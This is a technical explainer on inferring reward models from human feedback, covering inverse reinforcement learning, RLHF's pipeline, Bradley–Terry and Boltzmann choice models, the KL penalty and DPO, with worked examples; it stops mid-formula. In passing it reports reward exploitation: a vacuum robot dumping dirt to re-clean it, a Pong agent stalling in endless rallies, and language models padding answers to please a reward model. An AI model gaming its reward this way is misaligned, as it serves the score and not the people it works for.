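# Inferring Reward Models from Human Feedback: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Disagreement among Raters

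## Background: why rewards are inferred from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what reward would explain the behaviour of a person or other agent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly language models. People judge the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Both involve inferring a reward from evidence about people, because nobody knows how to write down the reward for most of what people want from a machine.

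### Policies and reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or for giving each action a probability. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

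Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe how a language model fits this setting, except that the reward is missing. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. For example, starting from "The color of the sky", the model adds "is", then "blue", then stops. A program can score a game of Go by whether it was won or lost, but it has no such result to use for a paragraph of advice.

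Much work on RLHF simplifies further by treating the whole response as one action. The unknown reward is then a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to response y for prompt x.

### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates the difficulty of writing a reward by hand with a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms for those and then has to tune the relative weights of all the terms.

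Omissions from a reward function matter because the trained system gives no weight to whatever is left out. The designer must therefore also specify what *not* to do, and Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that this is a much larger space. Testing catches only some omissions, because designers write a reward with certain scenarios in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) warn in *Inverse Reward Design* that the same reward can produce bad behaviour in a new scenario, such as a type of terrain that nobody considered. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

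"A good answer" is even harder to define. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses as its running example a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of language models. The model was asked whether it knew who the South African president is. One response was just the name Jacob Zuma, a former president. The other said that as of the model's last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, then added twenty words saying that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater (the person whose judgment becomes training data) chose the Ramaphosa answer.

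A reward for brevity gets this wrong. Rewarding answers that contain the right name works here, but it requires an answer key for every question anyone might ask, and it doesn't measure whether the twenty words of caution make the answer better or worse. A request for a bedtime story has no answer key. Yet the rater could choose between the answers in a few seconds.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

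In the three-page extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) proposed inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of the usual reinforcement learning problem. Part of the interest was scientific, since the inferred reward could serve as a computational model of what a human or an animal is trying to achieve. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then defined the problem precisely. The input is a Markov decision process without its reward function, plus behaviour assumed to be optimal, given either as a complete policy or as a finite set of recorded trajectories. The output is a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal.

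For a finite set of states they found an exact test. Label the expert's action in every state as action 1, write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under it and Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, and list the reward of each state in a vector R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. So the condition requires that, from every state, the expert's action lead on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour whatever, and so do many less silly rewards. Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus by a rule of thumb, choosing the reward that separates the expert's action most widely from the next best one, with a penalty on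 large rewards.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the method using driving as an example. The designer lists the features that might matter, such as pedestrians and stop signs, and the algorithm finds weights that make recorded human driving the best available behaviour. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Arora and Doshi report a helicopter project that used the same approach. It learned an expert operator's trade-offs among 24 features, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

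If the aim is to drive like the human, though, one could skip the reward and copy the driving. This method, called behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning on the expert's states and actions to train a policy that gives the expert's actions high probability. It is simple and often works, but errors compound. One wrong action takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no data and is likely to go wrong again. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem that if the clone errs at rate ε on the expert's own states, the best guarantee for the number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that allows 100 mistakes, or one at every step. If the learner instead practises on the states it reaches itself, with an expert there to label the right action, the bound is Tε, or one mistake. A reward function offers something similar without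 needing the expert there, because it can score states that appear in no demonstration.

The other argument for inferring the reward is that the goal stays the same when the environment changes, whereas even slight changes can make a copied policy useless. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This argument depends on having found the right reward, but an algorithm can succeed without it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their method yields a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to match the expert on the same task, but much less so for someone who plans to optimise the inferred reward in a different environment.

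### From demonstrations to comparisons

Some behaviours are impossible for people to demonstrate. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip by a simulated one-legged robot but cannot move its joints to perform one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people only to compare behaviours. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. One neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and a second learned a policy that earned high reward. The person kept comparing new clips as the policy improved. The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

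Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on much smaller problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could scale to larger ones with relatively little human feedback. On simulated robotics tasks, a learner trained on 700 human comparisons, with the true reward hidden from it, did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

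OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that continued text but often ignored instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, and the sequence of training steps, which became standard.

### The RLHF pipeline, step by step

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations (examples of the desired response), and GPT-3 trained on these for roughly 13,000 prompts. For the South African question, a contractor would write a good answer, and training would make the model more likely to produce it. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. It teaches the model to answer rather than ramble, but it requires people to write ideal responses, and most people find it far easier to pick the better of two responses.

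Next, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a rater compares and ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses at a time, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. In the simplest case there are two responses, and the record shows only that the rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer for this prompt, not why or by how much.

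The third step fits the reward model to these records, which cover 33,000 prompts. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts it so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher reward. It does this using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that one response is chosen over the other. After training, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, including one that gives just the name "Cyril Ramaphosa".

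Last, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards answers that score well. No person judges the answers at this stage, and without further checks the policy tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the task, and the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Liu and colleagues note that the symptoms in language models include padding and repetition that score well but that people dislike.

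The usual brake is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over π's responses of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely gave. The weight τ sets the price. The best policy has a simple form: it gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

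Suppose the two answers about South Africa were the only ones possible, the fine-tuned model gave the Zuma answer 60% of the time, and the reward model scored the Zuma answer 0 and the Ramaphosa answer 1. With τ = 5, the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 45% of the time, up from 40% before training. That rises to 64% with τ = 1 and 99% with τ = 0.2. A low τ is therefore useful when the reward is right, but it also makes the policy strongly favor the wrong answer when the reward is wrong.

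Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning step for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF as a form of IRL. Both methods observe what people do, posit a reward that would explain it, and optimise that reward. In IRL, an expert performs the task, whereas in RLHF a rater only chooses between attempts at it.

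### Where human preferences still matter in 2026

Human judgment is no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the tests and returns 1 or 0. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were trained this way. This method avoids having to infer a reward from noisy choices, but finding correct answers is still difficult when few attempts receive any reward. Liu and colleagues consider verifiable rewards a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because they do not capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on prompts with and without checkable answers, using both kinds of reward, and measures how far gains in one domain carry over to the other.

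The other alternative is AI feedback, in which a capable language model replaces the rater and picks the better response, often using a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI. It costs far less, and according to Liu and colleagues it can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Many systems still keep some human judgments to anchor the AI judge, because its biases otherwise pass directly into the reward. Using an AI rater also leaves open whose preferences the answers should represent.

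Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but it relies on the same assumption that a single hidden reward explains them.

### One reward, many raters

The reward function r(x, y) takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but not the person who judged them. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were a narrow group, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had passed a screening test. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much, which is some evidence that the reward was not specific to the original raters, though both groups came from the same vendors. PRISM, by contrast, drew on 1,500 people in 75 countries.

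The researchers' own wishes also influence the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and suspect that this helps explain why InstructGPT hedges on easy questions. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues also state that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

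Three raters might compare the earlier answer, with its twenty words of caution about South African politics, to a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa". The first values the caution. The second finds it tiresome and chooses the bare name. The third likes the caution but is tired, misreads the screen and clicks on the bare name by mistake. Because of cost, most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had a single judge, so researchers cannot tell the second rater's preference from the third's mistake, and the pipeline fits one reward to all three raters.

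## How a choice becomes evidence about reward

Because raters make mistakes, a single choice between two responses makes some rewards more plausible than others but does not prove which response has the higher reward. Calculating how much more plausible requires a model of how people choose, a formula that takes the rewards and returns the probability of each choice. Inference then works backwards from the choice a person made to the rewards that would have made it likely.

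### Options, grounding and the Boltzmann formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one such model covers demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback. To apply it, we first write down the set C of options the person chose from. When a rater compares two responses, both options are on the screen, but often the options are implicit. For example, someone who presses a robot's off switch could have left the robot alone, and that alternative is part of what makes the press informative.

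Inferring reward from a choice also requires a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, because rewards belong to behaviour and a button press has no reward of its own. In a comparison, each option is already a response, so ψ leaves it unchanged. For the off switch, Jeon and colleagues map pressing the switch to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and not pressing it to the path the robot was about to take. Pressing the switch therefore means choosing the first path over the second, so the robot can infer that the path it was about to take has a low reward. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" maps to all the paths that obey it, each equally likely.

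Given the options and the grounding, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. (If an option stands for several possible behaviours, r is their average reward.) This is Boltzmann-rational choice: the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices track reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as every alternative.

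### Where the exponential comes from

The formula is much older than RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this family of models to research on how people tell similar stimuli apart and how they choose between forms of urban transport. The usual derivation assumes that a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks the option that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula above exactly, and larger errors correspond to a lower β.

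Economists have long used the same idea, which they call dynamic discrete choice, to infer what people want from what they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a standard case in which a maintenance superintendent looks at the mileage of a bus engine and decides whether to keep or replace the engine. An economist can use many such decisions to estimate the running and replacement costs that the superintendent seems to have in mind. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that economists and IRL researchers use the same choice rule, although economists derive it from Gumbel errors and IRL researchers derive it from entropy.

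Jeon and colleagues add a derivation of the second kind. They assume that a person settles for "good enough", meaning that the expected reward of their choice is within some margin ε of the best available. Many patterns of choice satisfy this condition. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, which requires no further assumptions. A person with a wider margin has a lower β.

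These derivations make the formula a reasonable default, but they don't show that real raters choose this way. Later sections describe several ways in which raters depart from it.

### One formula for demonstrations and comparisons

Suppose the South African question has only three possible responses: the cautious Ramaphosa answer with reward 2, the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" with reward 1, and the Zuma answer with reward 0. With β = 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11.

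A contractor who writes a demonstration chooses among all three answers, and the formula gives the cautious one a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. If a rater sees only the cautious answer and the bare name, the Zuma answer drops out of the denominator, and the probability of choosing the cautious answer rises to 7.39/10.11, or 0.73.

| Choice | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cautious answer | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
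| Writes the bare name | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Writes the Zuma answer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Picks the cautious answer over the bare name | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Picks the cautious answer over the Zuma answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The person and the rewards are the same in both cases, and only the options differ. One can calculate the comparison probability from the demonstration probabilities by dividing 0.67 by 0.67 + 0.24, which gives 0.73 using unrounded values. This works because the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

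With two options the formula simplifies to

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(β · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the RLHF pipeline, and σ is the logistic function.

If the option set is instead every trajectory the person could have followed, the result is maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats both methods as cases of the Plackett–Luce model. That model gives the probability of picking one option out of K, or of ranking all K, and reduces to Bradley–Terry when K = 2.

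The name "maximum entropy" comes from another way to derive the same method. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from pedestrians. The weights that make the expert's trajectories most likely are those for which the model's trajectories have the same average features as the expert's. Many distributions over trajectories match these averages, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning also relied on matching features, but without a model of the expert's errors.

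Zhu and colleagues assume that the outcome of each action is certain. This fits a person writing text, who chooses the whole string. The formula would need adjusting for a driver on an icy road, who does not choose the whole trajectory because it depends partly on the ice.

Demonstrations are difficult to use in practice because the denominator can have too many terms to add up. Zeng and colleagues mention that the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. That allows about 10¹⁰² different twenty-token responses, each with its own exponential in the sum. On problems with few states, Ziebart's method avoids adding the terms one by one by calculating how often the model's trajectories visit each state. For larger problems, researchers approximate the sum, for example by sampling. A comparison needs only two exponentials, which a reward model can compute quickly.

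Jeon and colleagues also warn that an implicit option set may be wrong. If a contractor writes just "Cyril Ramaphosa", the formula treats this as a decision not to write the cautious answer, but perhaps the contractor never thought of adding the caution. A rater who sees both answers on the screen can't have overlooked one in quite the same way.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested much of this framework in ten simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They used a program to generate six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and trained a reward model on each. To avoid the huge denominator, they treated each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with a piece of random behaviour. Several types of feedback led to competitive policies, and demonstrations did best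 in the Swimmer task. This is decent evidence that different types of feedback can train the same kind of reward model, but weaker evidence about people, since the simulated feedback came from the true reward. The ratings also needed a separate loss, because Metz and colleagues fitted them as numbers rather than choices.

### Updating a belief about the rewards

The choice formula gives the probability of a choice if the rewards are known. Bayes' rule turns it around:

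P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

Here P(r) is the belief about the reward function before seeing the choice, and P(r | c) is the belief afterwards. Jeon and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL makes this same update from demonstrations.

Suppose a developer considers three initially equally likely explanations of what a person wants. The person may value accuracy and caution, or accuracy and brevity. The third possibility is that the person wrongly believes Zuma is still president, and dislikes the cautious answer less than the bare name because the cautious answer at least suggests checking. The table lists the rewards under each explanation, then the developer's belief in each after one observation, with β = 1.

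| Explanation | Cautious answer | Bare name | Zuma answer | Belief if the person picks the cautious answer over the bare name | Belief if the person writes the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and caution | 2 | 1 | 0 | 42% | 58% |
| Accuracy and brevity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16% | 21% |
| Thinks Zuma is president | 1 | 0 | 2 | 42% | 21% |

The comparison is evidence against brevity, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because the cautious answer scores one point higher than the bare name under both. The demonstration is evidence against both rivals to "accuracy and caution", because the person passed over the Zuma answer as well as the bare name. If the person also picks the cautious answer over the Zuma answer in a second comparison, the belief in "accuracy and caution" rises from 42% to 62%, slightly higher than after the single demonstration.

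Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern in a simulated environment. They measured the size of the region of possible rewards that remained consistent with the feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region when the feedback was five pieces of a single type. Comparisons left the smallest region when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank poor behaviours, while a perfect demonstrator reveals only the best behaviour.

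This reversal depends on feedback without errors. The demonstrator in the example, with β = 1, writes the bare name 24% of the time and the Zuma answer 9% of the time. With enough demonstrations, the learner could infer from the frequencies of these lapses that the bare name is better than the Zuma answer, and by how much, provided that the lapses follow the formula.

### The reward model's loss

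Computing a full probability distribution over reward functions is rarely practical when the reward function is a neural network with billions of parameters. Developers instead look for the single reward function that makes the raters' choices most likely, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

Take N comparisons, and write y⁺ for the response the rater chose and y⁻ for the one the rater rejected. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the N Bradley–Terry probabilities. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise, and dividing by N gives

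loss(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Standard RLHF trains the reward model with this loss. β no longer appears because developers set it to 1. Doubling β would have the same effect on the choices as doubling every reward, so setting β only fixes the units of reward.

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the chosen response is one point below. The correction also grows with the error. The gradient with respect to the reward difference has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

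Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose the cautious answer over the bare name. The loss on these comparisons is smallest when the reward difference is log(80/20), about 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. So the size of the fitted difference depends on how often raters disagree. If all 100 choose the cautious answer, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best response, then the best of what remains, and so on. In the example above, the probability of ranking the cautious answer first, the bare name second and the Zuma answer last is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the true reward if raters follow the model and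 the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With a lot of data, fitting whole rankings gives a more precise estimate, because the pairs within a ranking are not independent.

A good estimate of the reward does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues showed that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward falls well short of the best policy. A response that appears in few comparisons can get a high estimate by chance, and the policy will then pick it. They correct this by lowering the estimates for responses that the data cover poorly. They suggest that a penalty during policy training, as in InstructGPT, can have the same effect.

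### Reading the reward off the policy

The best policy under the KL penalty chooses responses as a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1/τ would, where τ is the weight of the penalty, except that it is also more likely to choose responses that were common under the reference policy π₀. We can therefore use IRL on the trained model, as on a person, to infer what reward would explain its behaviour.

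Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out the answer and built a training method on it. (They write β for the weight τ.) Start with the optimal policy in full:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses to the prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + τ log Z(x)

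In words, the reward of a response is high if training made the response more likely than it was before. The second term is impossible to compute for text, because it requires summing over all those possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves, for each comparison,

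−log σ(τ log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − τ log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this expression by adjusting the language model itself, using ordinary gradient descent on the comparisons. The expression contains no separate reward model. DPO needs no reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

We can check the formula on the earlier two-answer example. With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, training raised the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 40% to 64.4% and lowered that of the Zuma answer from 60% to 35.6%. The formula gives log(0.644/0.4) − log(0.356/0.6) = 0.48 + 0.52 = 1.00, which is the correct difference in reward.

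The formula needs the reference policy. Sun and van der Schaar's review gives a version without it, which would yield log(0.644/0.356), or 0.59. This underrates the Ramaphosa answer because it doesn't account for how uncommon that answer was under the reference policy. The review's version is right only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO loses no generality. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. Each family of such reward functions has a policy that represents it, so in this sense DPO still infers a reward.

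The two methods are equivalent in theory but can differ in practice. The derivation assumes that π is the optimal policy for some reward, whereas DPO trains any policy that lowers the loss. Zeng and colleagues give an example of the problem, adapted here to the South African answers. Suppose that the reference policy gives the cautious answer and the Zuma answer half the time each and never gives a recipe for soup. Raters choose the cautious answer over the Zuma answer. Standard RLHF moves probability from the Zuma answer to the cautious one, and the recipe stays at zero because the optimal policy multiplies its reference probability, which is zero. DPO's loss falls as the Zuma answer's probability goes to zero, but the loss does not depend on where that probability goes, so some of it can move to the recipe, which no rater has seen.

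Experiments comparing DPO with PPO have given mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues report a later comparison on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge, in which PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. According to Sun and van der Schaar, PPO can do better when well tuned, while DPO is more stable and easier to use.

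### Is RLHF a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as forms of IRL, but their table of problem settings lists them under "preference-based RL", in a separate row from inverse RL. Zeng and colleagues claim, more precisely, that RLHF's reward modelling is a special case of IRL in which the option set has only two members.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also take an IRL view of RLHF. They asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, then fitted a Boltzmann-style model of polite speech to the answers. The fitted weights estimate how much each language model trades honesty against kindness. In the models whose training they followed, the weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The method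 applies IRL to the models that RLHF produces, and it depends on treating the language models' outputs as choices that reflect a reward.

Other authors use "IRL" only for learning from demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the IRL problem as inferring a reward from expert demonstrations. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes IRL as learning from demonstrations and RLHF as learning from preferences. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) says that both aim to model an expert's reward but stresses how different their data are. The definition of RLHF also varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the term for any human feedback that defines the objective, and says that not all researchers agree.

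Fitting a reward model is IRL if IRL means inferring a reward from choices through a model of the chooser, but not if it means explaining how somebody performs a task, because the rater does not perform the task. There are several practical differences, and they matter more than the label.

Text generation has known dynamics, because adding a token to a text has a single, known result. A robot's designer, by contrast, may not know how the robot will move on a wet floor, and IRL methods often need many trials in the environment, or a model of it, to find out what a candidate reward would lead to. Text generation is hard instead because there are so many possible texts.

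RLHF for language models usually gives a whole response a single score. In the original IRL problem, an action can be good because of where it leads many steps later, so the learner has to work out long-run values before it can compare actions. Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments kept part of this structure, since the reward of a clip was the sum of the rewards of its steps. With one score per response, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, with one prompt, one action (the whole response) and one reward. This makes the reward much easier to fit, but the score doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

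The comparisons are usually fixed in advance, too. Christiano and colleagues kept gathering new ones as the policy improved, but Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset. Demonstrations are normally fixed as well, but many IRL methods refit the reward as the policy changes, contrasting the demonstrations with what the current policy produces. If the policy finds a bad response with a high reward, the next round lowers that reward. A reward model trained once on old comparisons isn't corrected this way. When Christiano and colleagues tried this in Pong, the result was endless rallies.

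The most important difference between ratings and demonstrations is that raters judge responses, while demonstrators write their own. A demonstration therefore depends on what comes easily to the person as well as on what they value. Zeng and colleagues' result reflects this, because the likelihood of a pair under their version of IRL matches the Bradley–Terry model only if the reference policy is uniform, meaning that the person has no habits that favour one response over another.

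Suppose a busy contractor, before thinking about quality, would by habit write the bare name 60% of the time, the Zuma answer 30% and the cautious answer 10%. The contractor's rewards are still 1, 0 and 2, with β = 1. Multiplying each habit's probability by the exponential of the answer's reward, then normalizing, gives the bare name a 61% chance of appearing as the demonstration and the cautious answer 28%. A learner that ignored the habits would conclude that the contractor thinks the bare name is better. As a rater, the same person would pick the cautious answer over the bare name 73% of the time, because choosing a long answer takes no more typing than choosing a short one. DPO can correct exactly for habits because the developer has a copy of the reference policy, but no one has a comparable model of the contractor's habits.

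## Learning a reward from demonstrations in language models

Transcripts of good support calls, hospital records of diagnoses and the best answers on Stack Exchange are all demonstrations, though no rater has compared them with alternatives. Developers usually fine-tune models to imitate such material. Since 2024, several groups have instead used it for IRL in the strict sense, inferring a reward from it and then training a language model to maximize that reward.

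### Two distances from the demonstrators

The demonstrators give response y to prompt x with probability p(y|x), and the model gives it with probability π(y|x). The goal of both copying and IRL is to bring π close to p. They can differ in how they measure the distance, because the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments.

The forward KL divergence averages over the demonstrators' responses:

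KL(p ‖ π) = average over y from p of [log p(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so minimising this distance means making log π(y|x) as high as possible on the demonstrations. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made this connection, and Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, turned it into a training method. The forward divergence is very large if the model almost never writes something that the demonstrators often write. Responses that only the model would write affect it much less. Fine-tuning therefore tends to spread probability over everything in the data, which researchers call mass-covering behaviour.

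The reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own responses:

KL(π ‖ p) = average over y from π of [log π(y|x) − log p(y|x)]

Here the objective penalizes the model heavily for writing what the demonstrators would not, but only lightly for leaving out one of their common styles, so the model can concentrate on part of the data (mode-seeking behaviour). The term log p(y|x) is hard to compute because it requires the probability that a contractor would have written a response the model has just generated, and nobody has a formula for that probability.

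A classifier gets around this. Train a judge on equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses, and let D(x, y) be its estimate of the probability that response y is a demonstration. The best possible judge gives

D(x, y) = p(y|x) / [p(y|x) + π(y|x)]

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p/π, and taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = log p(y|x) − log π(y|x)

To minimise the reverse divergence, the model has to maximise the average of the right-hand side, so log D − log(1 − D) can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Suppose contractors give the cautious Ramaphosa answer 60% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time. The ideal judge's D is then 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. If contractors give the Zuma answer 5% of the time and the model gives it 40%, D is 0.11 and the reward is −2.08.

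Unlike a rater's utility, this reward depends on the current model. Once the model matches the demonstrators, D is one half for everything they write and the reward is zero. The judge therefore has to keep training alongside the model, and the final judge is not a lasting measure of quality. Related methods use other distances. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known method from robotics, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and related to the two above, according to Sun and van der Schaar's 2025 review.

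### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, showed that fine-tuning already produces a reward for every token, with no judge at all. Their proof applies the maximum-entropy form of IRL one token at a time. After the text s, the model picks token a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where Q(s, a) is the reward for the token plus the value of the text it leads to, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. An existing IRL method, inverse soft Q-learning, searches for the Q that maximises the following quantity, averaged over demonstrations:

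Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s′)] − V(s₀)

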